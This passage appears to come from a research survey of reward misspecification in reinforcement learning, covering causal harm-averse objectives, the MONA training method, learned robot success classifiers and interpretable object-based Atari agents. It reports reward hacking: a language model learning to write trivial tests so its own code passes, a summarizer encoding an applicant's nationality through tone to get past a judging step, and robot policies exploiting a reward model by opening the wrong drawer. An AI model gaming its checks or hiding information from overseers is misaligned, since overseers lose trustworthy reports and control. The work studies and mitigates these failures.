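Richens and colleagues prove that a designer cannot, in general, get the same caution from an ordinary reward, for example by adding an extra penalty for deaths after treatment 2. For any objective that depends only on the context, the action and the outcome, and under mild conditions on the user's preferences, there is some change in the environment after which an agent maximizing that objective may choose needlessly harmful actions, even if it retrains. The proof constructs environments that have the same outcome statistics for every action but differ in how much harm the actions cause. The objective ranks the actions identically in all of these environments, so its ranking must be wrong in at least one.

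The theorem does not establish how likely such a change is, and its proof also reveals a problem with the proposed remedy. If two environments produce the same outcome data, a harm-averse agent cannot determine from that data which one it is in. Richens and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the agent already has the right causal model.

Their own treatments show how much this assumes. A randomized trial would find recovery rates of 80%, 80% and, without treatment, 50%. For either treatment, these figures allow any level of harm from 0 up to

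$$\min\{P(\text{recover untreated}),\, P(\text{die treated})\} = \min\{0.5,\, 0.2\} = 0.2$$

The trial data cannot distinguish the treatment that harms nobody from the one that kills ten patients who would have lived. A doctor who knows about the allergy can, but the recovery figures don't include that information. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) states the general result that even complete observational and experimental data usually narrow quantities like the number of patients harmed only to a range.

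Richens and colleagues suggest using the highest harm in the range when the model is unknown, which guarantees that the agent is at least as cautious as intended. Here the agent would assign both treatments a harm of 0.2, which leaves them tied. With $\lambda$ above 1.5, it would withhold both, including the one that saves 30 patients in 100 and harms none.

A more realistic test used a dose-response model of the drug aripiprazole, fitted to trial data. In this model, a dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%. Both figures depend on the model's assumption that each patient's random factors stay fixed when the dose changes. No trial can check this assumption, because nobody receives two doses at once.

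Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state the corresponding assumption explicitly. Their harm estimate depends on $\rho$, the correlation between a patient's outcomes under two treatments, which the data do not determine. Suppose one treatment is better on average by half a standard deviation, and outcomes vary equally under both. Their formula gives a harm rate of 36% if $\rho$ is 0, 31% if it is 0.5, and zero if it is 1. They trained treatment policies on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients. The ordinary policy had an average outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of 0.268. Policies with a harm penalty had average outcomes of 4.90 to 5.70 and harm rates of 0.065 to 0.130, depending on the penalty and the assumed $\rho$. They rightly recommend trying several values of $\rho$. But they report the same 0.268 for the ordinary policy at every value, so their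 results probably understate how uncertain the harm rates are.

### When the graph is wrong

An error in the graph becomes an error in the objective. In the ice-cream example, suppose the agent has a sensor that reports whether the path is clear. The designer draws an arrow from barging to the sensor but forgets the one from the person's position to the sensor. Holding the position fixed then leaves the sensor reading free to change, and barging scores 10 again, even though the written objective still appears to protect the person.

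Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis requires known causal relationships, but add that designers often know some of them because they built the reward themselves. This is reasonable for the arrow from clicks to reward, but it helps much less with the arrow from posts to opinions. Farquhar and colleagues concede that in real settings it is unclear even which variables to include. They also note that experiments cannot identify path-specific effects that extend beyond one time step, though a simulator can compute them.

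Competent people draw different causal graphs of the same problem. A reward model, which learns from human preferences to score a chatbot's answers, can learn to base its scores on irrelevant features such as length. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) treats such features as a separate cause and tries to make the score independent of them, but acknowledges that exact independence is infeasible without examples such as the same answer at half the length. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) instead divides the causes of an answer into the intention behind the prompt and everything unrelated to that intention. Each method discards what its graph marks as irrelevant.

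### Use with learned models

Few researchers have trained models on these objectives, and the experiments are small. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, 2023) tests path-specific objectives as a way to prevent deception in two simple games. The HIV policies are a larger case, but the patients are synthetic and there are only four possible treatments.

The closest work on language models is *MONA*, a training method from Google DeepMind (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). It rewards each action only for its immediate result and for an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later. The agent therefore gains no reward through an action's later effects, whereas a path-specific objective excludes only the effects that pass through a chosen variable. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues use an influence diagram to prove that the agent has no control incentive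 over later states or rewards.

In an experiment with MONA, Gemini 1.5 Flash was trained to write tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, and its code did badly on better tests it had not seen. With MONA, it received less reward during training but wrote better code.

In another of their experiments, a model had to summarize loan applications without revealing the applicant's nationality, and then decide on them from the summary alone. MONA worked when approval came from judging the summary. When approval came from letting a frozen model finish the task and scoring the decision, the agent learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone. The second method made approval depend on outcomes, which added a single causal arrow that the proof had ruled out.

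MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step, and the agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer who gives approval. MONA also rules out good strategies that the overseer does not understand. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend it for the systems of their time.

In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025) had language models draw influence diagrams of their own tasks and consult them as text before acting. On a benchmark of harmful code, GPT-4o refused 47% of requests with this method, compared with 31% under a standard safety prompt. The diagram serves as advice, since the model is not trained to maximize the diagram's utility nodes. An automatic check rejects diagrams with loops or disconnected parts but does not test whether the arrows are correct.

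## What happens when an agent optimizes a learned detector or success classifier?

Suppose a robot opens the middle drawer in 5% of its attempts, and a success classifier labels 98% of successes and 98% of failures correctly. Out of 1,000 attempts, the classifier rewards 49 of the 50 successes and 19 of the 950 failures, so more than a quarter of the rewarded attempts are failures. Those 19 failures may share a feature, such as a gripper that hides the drawer front from the camera, whereas unrelated errors would mostly average out during training. Training makes rewarded behaviour more frequent, and blocking the camera may be easier to learn than opening a drawer. If the robot learns to block the camera every time, the classifier's accuracy on its attempts falls from 98% to zero, even though the classifier has not changed. The policy has then learned to produce the classifier's errors, whereas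 noisy labels mislead a reward machine because errors accumulate.

Exploration also takes the robot into scenes unlike those where the classifier did well. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, asked a vision-language model whether a simulated robot had closed a faucet. When the arm was near where an expert's would have been, the model was right every time. When the arm was elsewhere, the model recognized only 20% of the successes and 80% of the failures, which is no better than answering "failed" at random 80% of the time. Liu and colleagues therefore query the model only about the frame that most resembles a generated video of success, and they give it a reference image of the finished task. Their method beat other rewards based on vision-language models on all 12 simulated tasks they tried. However, because it judges each attempt by the frame that looks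 most like success, a momentary resemblance could earn a reward.

### From example outcomes to general reward models

Showing a finished task is often easier than writing a reward for it. In *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) let a person supply examples of the desired outcome, such as images of a block at its goal. The simplest way to use these examples is to train a classifier to separate them from states that a random policy reaches, then keep the classifier fixed as the reward. Fu and colleagues warned that an agent can exploit such a classifier just as it can exploit a handwritten reward.

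Their method, VICE, keeps retraining the classifier. In each round the agent acts, the classifier learns to separate the success examples from what the agent has just done, and the agent learns to raise its score. A state that fools the classifier in one round becomes a negative example in the next. The classifier has the form

$$D(s,a) = \frac{p_\theta(s,a)}{p_\theta(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

and the reward is $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which simplifies to $\log p_\theta(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$. The first term is the learned score for success. The second discourages the policy from settling too early on a few predictable actions.

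In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to crawl to a goal 3 m away. With the fixed classifier, it finished an average of 2.7 m from the goal in one version of the task and 3.9 m in another. With VICE, it finished about 0.6 m away in both. VICE also did better than a reward for actually being at the goal, probably because its scores helped guide the robot there. These results show that the fixed classifier was a bad reward, but not whether the robot exploited it or learned nothing from it.

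VICE treats even the agent's real successes as negative examples, so the classifier at the end of training cannot also serve as an independent test of success. It also needed 500 to 10,000 success examples per task. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) dropped the requirement that each example include the robot's action, and added active queries to the user.

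More recent work trains one reward model for many robots and tasks. Public robot datasets contain mostly successful demonstrations, so such a model has few failures to learn from. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) created failures by pairing the videos with different instructions. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows a failure if the instruction is to clean the pot. They also cut videos short to show partial progress. They trained a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters on about 45,000 examples to score attempts from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect). On a human-checked test set, its average error was 0.67 points, the lowest of 22 models.

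Lee and colleagues used the model as a reward on a real arm in two tasks:

| Source of reward | Open a drawer | Move a toy monkey onto a towel |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 10% | 5% |
| Person | 90% | 75% |
| RoboReward-8B | 80% | 50% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 45% | 10% |

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model specialized for robotics, once scored an attempt 5 out of 5 even though the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut. In simulation, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on held-out recordings and the success of policies trained with that model. They concluded that a reward model's accuracy on a fixed dataset is a good guide to how useful it will be.

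In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a model on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. For each frame, Robometer estimates the robot's progress and the probability that it has succeeded. It also learned to predict which of two recordings better follows an instruction. In some pairs, one recording showed a different task, so that the model would learn to score the task in the instruction. On a real robot that had to move a bowl from a dish rack to a table, training with Robometer raised the success rate from 20% to 85%, while training with a smaller RoboReward model raised it to 55%. According to Liang and colleagues, RoboReward often gave its maximum score for unrelated behaviour such as picking up the wrong object, which ended attempts early and reinforced the mistake.

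### CriticHack's drawer experiment

Robometer's training seemed to address exactly this error. *CriticHack* tested whether a policy trained on Robometer would still learn to act on the wrong object, and whether the standard checks would reveal it.

In the main task, a simulated robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends up at least 54 mm open. A failed attempt is a *wrong-object failure* if the robot opens the upper drawer more than 20 mm further, and an "other failure" otherwise. The researchers determined these outcomes from the simulator's record of the drawers' positions, which the reward models never received.

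The robot used a diffusion policy, which generates motor commands by gradually removing noise from random numbers. The policy was first trained on demonstrations, without any learned reward. Each training run then adjusted it over 5,040 attempts. Robometer received eight frames of each attempt and the instruction "open the middle drawer", and the reward was its estimated probability of success at the last frame. Control runs used the same starting policy, algorithm and number of attempts, but their reward was a true measure of how far the middle drawer was open at the end, as a fraction of 54 mm and capped at 1.

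The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test attempts and committed wrong-object failures in 14.1%. Training changed these rates by the following numbers of percentage points:

| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

All five Robometer runs increased both outcomes. The difference in wrong-object failures between Robometer and true completion was 9.2 points, with a 95% interval from about 5 to 13, and it was 8.3 points after the researchers added three more runs for each reward. Everything else was the same, so the reward caused the difference. Someone who monitored only the success rate would have seen it climb from 17% to 27% and concluded that training was working.

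The published method rewards the agent for estimated progress at every step and ends an attempt when the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a separate set of drawer attempts, 89% of wrong-object failures triggered this stopping rule, but only 73% of successes did.

The effect was smaller from a second starting policy, which had already trained against both reward models on a different cabinet layout. Robometer raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8, while a true reward raised success by 13.3 and slightly reduced wrong-object failures. For this policy, the researchers compared attempts from the same starting conditions before and after training. Over the five Robometer runs, 302 failures of other kinds became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures, while only 45 successes became wrong-object failures. Training mostly replaced aimless attempts with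 purposeful ones, many of which went to the wrong drawer.

The researchers then ran the policies on a real Franka arm with a matching cabinet, without further training, for 120 attempts per condition. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of attempts, compared with 10.0% after training on true completion and 24.2% after training on Robometer. The 14.2-point gap between the two trained policies has a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 points, so its direction is much clearer than its size. Success rates were 10.8% for the starting policy, 20.0% after training on true completion and 17.5% after training on Robometer.

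### What the accuracy figure hides

The other standard check is whether the reward model can tell successes from failures. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer had an AUROC of 0.850. But when *CriticHack* compared successes with wrong-object failures alone, the AUROC was only 0.539.

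The overall figure is a weighted average. Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-object failures, or 17%. The rest were mostly attempts that achieved little, and Robometer ranked successes above them with an AUROC of 0.914:

$$0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.914 \approx 0.850$$

Because AUROC is an average, a rare kind of failure hardly affects it, however badly the model ranks that failure. If a detector scored 1% of failures above every success and ranked all the others perfectly, its AUROC would still be 0.99. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.993 for an open success detector on new attempts by a familiar type of robot, and 0.890 on attempts from unfamiliar labs and robots. Neither figure measures whether a policy could exploit the detector, and Chen does not test it as a reward.

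To find out what determined Robometer's scores, the researchers rescored 3,584 drawer attempts under different instructions. With "open the middle drawer", the average score was 0.68 for attempts that opened the middle drawer and 0.62 for wrong-object failures. With "open the top drawer", the first average should have fallen and the second should have risen, but they were 0.75 and 0.60. With "pick up the cup", all scores fell to about 0.01. Robometer's score depends on the kind of task in the instruction but hardly on which drawer it names. RoboReward-8B had the same fault.

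If a designer used Robometer as the detector for open(middle drawer), a high score would indicate little more than that the robot had opened some drawer. An auditor would have to test Robometer on attempts that opened a different drawer to expose this problem.

Both reward models had the fault even though they had trained on mismatched instructions. This is probably because two tasks drawn at random from a large dataset usually differ in much more than the position of a drawer, so a model can tell them apart without learning to use words like "middle". *CriticHack* recommends training examples in which a robot performs the requested action on another object in the same scene.

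### Which outcomes grow

Robometer did not prefer wrong-object failures to successes on the starting policy's attempts. Their average score was 0.61, compared with 0.64 for successes. To see why they grew anyway, consider an idealized version of training, in which the new policy $\pi$ seeks reward but pays a price for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$:

$$\max_\pi \; \sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\, r(\tau) \;-\; \beta \sum_\tau \pi(\tau) \log \frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}$$

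Here $\tau$ is a complete attempt, $\pi(\tau)$ is its probability and $r(\tau)$ is its reward. The second sum is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. A small $\beta$ makes moving cheap and so allows stronger optimization. Setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(\tau)$ to zero, with a multiplier $\mu$ to keep the probabilities summing to 1, gives

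$$r(\tau) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)} - \beta - \mu = 0$$

and therefore

$$\pi(\tau) = \frac{\pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is whatever number makes the total 1. The best policy keeps all the old attempts and multiplies the probability of each by $e^{r/\beta}$.

The drawer figures can illustrate this, on the simplifying assumption that every attempt of one kind gets that kind's average score. The overall average score was 0.32, which implies about 0.18 for other failures. With $\beta = 0.5$:

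| Outcome | Starting share | Score | $e^{r/0.5}$ | Share × factor | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 0.618 | 30% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 0.476 | 23% |
| Other failure | 68.8% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 0.985 | 47% |

The last column divides each product by the sum of the products, 2.08. Successes and wrong-object failures both become more common, replacing the low-scoring attempts that made up most of the starting policy's behaviour. With $\beta = 0.1$, the shares would be 61%, 37% and 2%. The small advantage of successes over wrong-object failures starts to matter only when few other failures are left to replace.

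For weak optimization there is a simple rule. If $p_\beta(c)$ is the new share of outcome $c$, then as $1/\beta$ increases from zero,

$$\frac{d \log p_\beta(c)}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathbb{E}[r \mid c] - \mathbb{E}[r]$$

An outcome becomes more common if its average reward is higher than the average over all attempts. The average reward for wrong-object failures is 0.29 above that overall average, so they become more common. *CriticHack* notes that earlier work derived the same condition to explain why training on human feedback makes language models more sycophantic.

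The researchers also made the calculation without the simplifying assumption. They reweighted all 512 starting attempts by their individual scores and chose $\beta$ to match the rise in reward from training. This predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures, while the actual increases averaged 10.0 and 10.2 points over eight runs. The formula correctly predicted that both would rise, but it underestimated the rise in wrong-object failures. It can only change how often existing behaviour occurs, while real training also creates new behaviour.

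Strong optimization can be worse because it favors whichever outcome gets the very highest scores. Among 20,992 attempts collected from the second starting policy and its trained versions, 13 of the 16 with the highest Robometer scores were wrong-object failures. In a more restricted set of experiments, the researchers froze the policy and trained only a choice among 24 fixed noise patterns. In one of these runs, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, and successes fell from 12 to 4, a large enough drop for the success rate to reveal the problem. Wrong-object failures clearly increased in only 11 of the 29 restricted settings, and in none of the six that combined the drawer task with an older reward model called LIV.

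### The same reward with the cubes swapped

In the second task, the robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block and leave a decoy cube alone. The starting policy was trained on demonstrations that stacked each cube equally often, and it mostly chose a cube by its position. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks that used the cube from the second position.

With the red cube in the first position and a nearly red decoy in the second, Robometer's average score was 0.67 for stacks of the decoy and 0.55 for correct stacks. The researchers predicted before training that wrong-object stacks would increase, and training on Robometer raised them from 20% to 69% of attempts. Training on a reward for true success eliminated them. The researchers predicted no increase with the two cubes swapped, and wrong-object stacks fell from 18% to zero under Robometer. The prediction also held in a third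 arrangement, with the red cube first and a decoy that was sometimes blue. Wrong-object stacks again fell from 18% to zero, because Robometer distinguished blue from red well enough to outweigh its bias toward the second position.

Task success rose above 80% in the second and third arrangements. In the second, the policy succeeded largely because the right cube was in the position that Robometer scored more highly. A team that had tested only that arrangement would have seen no reason to distrust the reward.

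### A check before training

The growth rule uses only the starting policy's behaviour, so a designer can apply it before training. *CriticHack* proposes running the starting policy once, labelling each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and scoring each one with the reward model. The designer then compares the average score of wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they could replace. If the wrong-object failures score higher, training will probably make them more common. The check took between 120 and 512 attempts in these experiments, about a tenth or less of the number used in one training run.

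Its predictions were right in all nine studies where the researchers applied it, and seven of those predictions were made before training. It also gave a warning on real camera images. In the starting policy's 120 attempts on the Franka arm, Robometer gave wrong-object failures an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.34 for successes and 0.10 overall.

The difficult part is deciding which attempts a wrong-object failure could replace. On the drawer task, it could replace any attempt. In stacking, the policy chose between two positions, so a wrong stack replaced a correct one, and the right comparison was with successes alone. That comparison would have wrongly indicated no problem in the first drawer study, where wrong-object failures scored 0.61 and successes 0.64. The designer therefore has to understand how the policy fails as well as how the reward model scores its attempts.

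A warning means the reward has to change. Stopping early does not solve the problem, because wrong-object failures from the second starting policy increased at every checkpoint, by 0.7, 2.0, 2.7 and finally 3.8 points. Another idea is to score each attempt under both instructions and subtract the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer". This made matters worse, because attempts that opened the middle drawer had scored higher when the instruction named the top one.

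### Putting the other drawers back

The repair that worked changes the images Robometer receives, without modifying Robometer itself. After an attempt, the simulator restores each of the eight moments that Robometer will score. It returns every object that the instruction does not name to its initial position, keeps the robot and the named objects where they were at that moment, and renders the image again. If the robot opened the upper drawer and the instruction did not name it, Robometer receives images in which that drawer has not moved.

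The average score of wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while successes still scored 0.61. The check therefore predicted that wrong-object failures would not grow. Training on this re-rendered reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, about the same as training on true completion. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19% to 82%, with no wrong-object stacks. On the Franka arm, the resulting policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of attempts instead of 24.2%. When the researchers re-rendered the images without moving anything back, wrong-object failures increased as before, so the improvement came from the reset.

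An apparently simpler fix is to give no reward if the robot moves any object that the instruction does not name. This is the condition ¬moved(top) ∧ ¬moved(bottom) from the earlier drawer goal, with a threshold of 1 mm instead of 1 cm. But 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes had moved another drawer by more than 1 mm, so the robot had few rewarded successes to learn from. After training on this rule, successes fell from 88 to 25 out of 512. Wrong-object failures also fell, from 72 to 29, mostly because the robot now achieved very little. A looser threshold would reward more successes but would also allow larger movements of the wrong drawer, and someone would have to choose it again for every task.

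The re-rendered reward avoids this choice because it doesn't change when the robot moves other objects. It closely resembles the path-specific objective, $U(a, Z_{\bar a})$, with the positions of the other drawers as $Z$ and leaving them alone as the default. Like that objective, it gives the robot no reason to avoid accidents. If the robot knocked over a glass in the path of the middle drawer, the simulator would set the glass upright again before Robometer scored the attempt.

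### Exact object state and its substitutes

Robometer and RoboReward turn images and an instruction into a score without explicitly representing objects. The check and the repair both add information about objects. The check requires a record of which drawer moved. The researchers took this from the simulator, but a person could also label a few hundred videos. The repair requires a structured model of the scene: a list of objects, their positions at each moment, a way to decide which ones the instruction names, and a renderer.

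This is good evidence that object structure can help people define a failure, measure it and remove the reward for it. It is weaker evidence for structured models that a robot learns, because the simulator's positions were exact and the policy had no way to corrupt them. On a robot that trains in the real world, a detector would have to supply the positions, and the policy could learn to fool that detector too. Training in simulation avoids the problem, as the Franka results show, but only for tasks that somebody can simulate well enough. A designer who has exact positions can often reward true completion directly, which worked equally well here, but re-rendering removes the need to write a success test for each new task.

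An unstructured classifier can also do well if it learns from the right failures. *CriticHack* trained a small classifier for the drawer task on features from the robot's cameras, using 384 labelled attempts, some from policies that had already trained against a learned reward. The classifier gave wrong-object failures an average score of 0.05, below the overall average of 0.12. With this classifier as the reward, the second starting policy's success rose by 15.8 points and its wrong-object failures fell by 1.2 points.

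Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff*, found a similar benefit from training on a policy's own failures. They asked models which of two images from simulated kitchen tasks showed more progress. Gemini 3 was right 54.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A much smaller model reached 93.6% after training on successes and failures of the same policy from the same starting positions. When it trained on successes alone, its accuracy at comparing a success with a failure was 26% lower. They used this model to choose among a handful of candidate actions rather than as a training reward, which gives a policy far less opportunity to find the model's mistakes.

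VICE had already used the agent's latest behaviour as negative examples in 2018. The newer methods also need labels that separate the agent's failures from its successes. For the drawer classifier, these labels came from the simulator's record of the drawers' positions, so even the reward without explicit objects depended on object state during training. The classifier also covers only one task, and it would need new labels if a policy failed in a new way.

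## Does object structure help people find and correct a wrong goal?

In the drawer experiments, object positions helped researchers check a reward, but the policy was still a neural network that nobody could read. An agent can also choose its actions based on a list of named objects, which gives people something to read if they suspect it has learned the wrong goal. Atari 2600 games are a convenient test of whether this helps, because pixel-based and object-based agents have played the same games and the player's intended goal is in each game's manual.

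Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built object-based agents called SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck agents) for nine of these games. A SCoBot represents the game's state as objects and relations, as a structured world model does, but does not predict what will happen next. The experiments therefore test whether this representation makes a fault easier to find and correct, but not how well a planner could use it.

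### From screen to decision tree

In Pong, two paddles on opposite sides of the screen hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the ball gets past the other paddle. The first to 21 points wins, so the final margin lies between −21 and 21. A SCoBot picks each move in three stages:

$$\text{frames} \xrightarrow{\;\omega\;} \text{objects} \xrightarrow{\;\mu\;} \text{relations} \xrightarrow{\;\rho\;} \text{action}$$

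The object extractor, $\omega$, turns recent frames into a list of objects, with each object's kind, size, colour, orientation, and current and previous positions. For Pong, the list might include the agent's paddle at height 100, the ball at 118 and the enemy's paddle at 120.

The relation extractor, $\mu$, applies functions that people chose in advance, such as speed or distance along one axis. From the list above, it would compute a vertical distance of 18 pixels between the agent's paddle and the ball, and 20 between the two paddles.

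The action selector, $\rho$, begins as a small neural network that learns by trial and error from 20 million frames of play. An algorithm called VIPER then copies it into a decision tree, a set of nested yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) describes how VIPER plays the game with the current tree, records the action the network would have taken in each state the tree reached, and fits a new tree to those actions. VIPER gives the most weight to states where a bad action would do the most harm.

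The stages are called bottlenecks because each one receives only what the previous one passes on. If the extractor leaves out the ball's colour, no action can depend on it. People can therefore change an agent by pruning objects, properties, relations or actions. They can also add a reward written as a weighted sum of relations, like the one for the drawers. Delfosse and colleagues call agents trained with such changes "guided".

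### The wrong paddle

An unguided SCoBot won at Pong by an average of 17.2 points. Delfosse and colleagues traced its decision tree through one moment of play and found that the agent was largely ignoring the ball and basing its action on the vertical distance between the two paddles.

It could win this way because the game makes the enemy's paddle follow the ball with a short delay. They measured how closely it does so by letting a random agent play for 100,000 frames and recording the heights of the ball and the enemy's paddle every tenth frame. The Pearson correlation was 99.6% and the Spearman correlation, which compares only the rank order of the heights, was 99.5%. They suggest that the paddle may even be a more reliable guide than the ball, because the ball flickers on the screen.

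Pixel-based agents turned out to have the same fault, which the usual way of inspecting them, importance maps, had not revealed. These maps highlight the parts of an image that most influence a network's choice. In Pong, they highlighted both paddles and the ball, as one would expect for an agent that returns the ball and aims it past its opponent. The enemy's paddle did matter, but as Kohler and colleagues point out, such methods show which inputs affect a decision and not how the agent uses them. The SCoBot's tree showed how the agent used them, because a person could read the comparison between the two paddles and the resulting move.

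Following attention over time has the same limitation. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tracked ten agents on each of three custom versions of Pong. The agents' attention went first to the displayed scores, then to the ball, then to the opponent's paddle and then to their own. In the versions with two balls, changing the reward changed which ball the agents attended to, so attention carries some information about goals. But an agent that aims past its opponent and one that copies its opponent would both attend to the opponent's paddle.

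The decisive test hid the enemy's paddle but left it in play. A player who watches the ball should still be able to return it, but the pixel agents and the unguided SCoBots fell to the level of random play, which loses by about 20.7 points.

Delfosse and colleagues then removed the enemy from the list of objects and trained the agent again. The guided SCoBot won ordinary Pong by 17.5 points and could also play when the enemy was hidden, using steep shots that the enemy struggles to reach. A second fix was to add a reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball, which also produced agents that did not rely on the enemy and sped up early learning. An untrained agent normally makes a winning shot about once every 2,230 steps, while a beginner trained with this reward made one about every 820 steps.

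A drawback of pruning is that the guided agent cannot aim away from an enemy it does not represent. This did little harm in Pong, but an expert who misjudged which objects matter could easily remove something the agent needs.

The object structure helped researchers find a problem they had missed in about a decade of using Pong, because reading the SCoBot's tree gave them a reason to hide that particular paddle. Hiding the paddle established the fault in the pixel agents, though anyone could have run that test without building a SCoBot. The structure also reduced the repair to deleting one object and retraining.

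It is less clear whether the agent had a wrong *goal*. Delfosse and colleagues compare this case with an earlier experiment on CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin always lay at the end of the level during training. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agents ignored it and ran to the end, so they were competently pursuing something else. The Pong agents, by contrast, stopped playing well. They had learned to stay level with the enemy's paddle, which could be a goal in its own right or just a bad way of locating the ball, but pruning works in either case.

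### Wrong rewards in Kangaroo and Skiing

Pong's official reward is a good one, but Kangaroo's is a poor match for the goal in its manual, which is for a mother kangaroo to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey from monkeys. Punching monkeys earns more points in total than climbing to the joey, so agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch. The unguided SCoBot averaged 2,777 points without completing the level, not far below a human reference score of 3,035.

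Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for progress towards the joey. Let $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ be the distances in pixels that the kangaroo moves to the right and upwards in one step, and number the floors from 0 at the top to 3 at the bottom. Their code then pays

$$r = \begin{cases} \;\;\,\Delta x + \Delta y/5 & \text{on floors 1 and 3} \\ -\Delta x + \Delta y/5 & \text{on floors 0 and 2} \end{cases}$$

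The guided SCoBots completed the level every time and scored 4,050.

This formula rewards moving right along the bottom floor, up, left along the next floor, and up again. Whoever wrote it already knew the solution. The formula also depends on the layout of the level. Walking back cancels the reward for walking forward, so pacing along one floor gains nothing. But if the kangaroo could drop from the left end of floor 2 to floor 3, each circuit would earn a reward of about twice the width of a floor, and the agent could repeat it for more reward, like the robot that kept gripping and releasing the drawer handle.

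The guided agents differed from the unguided ones in more than their reward. For Kangaroo, the experts also hid all but the two nearest objects and removed every action that combines a movement with a punch. Some of the improvement may come from making punching less convenient, and the experiment does not separate this from the effect of the reward.

Skiing has a different problem, delayed reward. The player has to pass between pairs of flags on the way down a slope. The game takes off points as time passes but counts the flags only at the end, so an agent has great difficulty connecting the flag score to its earlier turns. Pixel agents and unguided SCoBots both averaged −23,004, worse than the −17,098 of random play.

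The first attempt at a better reward used the skier's horizontal distances from the next two flags, but the agent learned to stop between them. Delfosse and colleagues then added a reward for downhill speed, and the average score rose to −6,530, which is 83% of the way from random play to the human reference score of −4,336.

This version of the reward failed even though it used exact positions and relations that anyone can read, and it was clear what a skier should do. A careful reader could have seen that nothing in the reward required the skier to move, but this was noticed only when a trained agent stood still. The readable terms then made the fault easy to correct by adding one more term.

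### What people and the emulator supplied

In all these experiments, the object list came from OCAtari, a tool that reads positions from the game's memory. The list is nearly perfect, and the agent cannot corrupt it. To approximate a real detector, Delfosse and colleagues gave each object a 5% chance of going undetected and added random errors to its position, with a standard deviation of 3 pixels on each axis. Agents trained under these conditions did about as well as before in every game except Kangaroo.

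This test used agents whose action selector was still a neural network, so it doesn't show whether the decision trees would still work with noisy objects, or whether a person could still spot the Pong fault in a tree trained on them. Random errors are also less harmful than errors that share a cause and that training can make more frequent. Robometer's errors were of this second kind, which is why the drawer robot did badly. An agent could exploit rewards like those for Kangaroo and Skiing in the same way if a learned detector supplied the object positions.

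People also chose the relations. When Delfosse and colleagues removed them, the decision trees did worse in six of the nine games, while the neural versions did noticeably worse only in Seaquest, a submarine game. A tree that tests one number at a time cannot easily work out a distance from two positions, as a network can. The readable trees therefore depend much more on people having chosen the right relations.

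Kohler and colleagues reduced this dependence with INTERPRETER, a method that gives the tree the difference between every pair of numbers in the state, so nobody has to choose which distances along an axis to include. It then converts the tree into a short Python program that a person can edit. With 64 nodes, these programs matched or beat the networks they copied in six of eight Atari games, though no program of that size was good enough in Tennis. Kohler and colleagues also criticize VIPER because its trees can have too many rules for anyone to interpret, even though every rule is visible.

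The experts' most important contribution was knowing what the agent was supposed to do. The tree let them see that the agent was matching the other paddle's height, but not that this was a mistake. Someone who had never seen Pong could follow every branch and find nothing wrong, especially since the agent was winning.

### Easier games, worse scores

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of test to 17 games. It used HackAtari, which modifies Atari games, usually to make them easier or to change only the colours. The agents had trained on the ordinary games and got no practice on the modified ones. An agent that has learned the intended task should do no worse on an easier version. In a separate study, 128 people played some of the same games.

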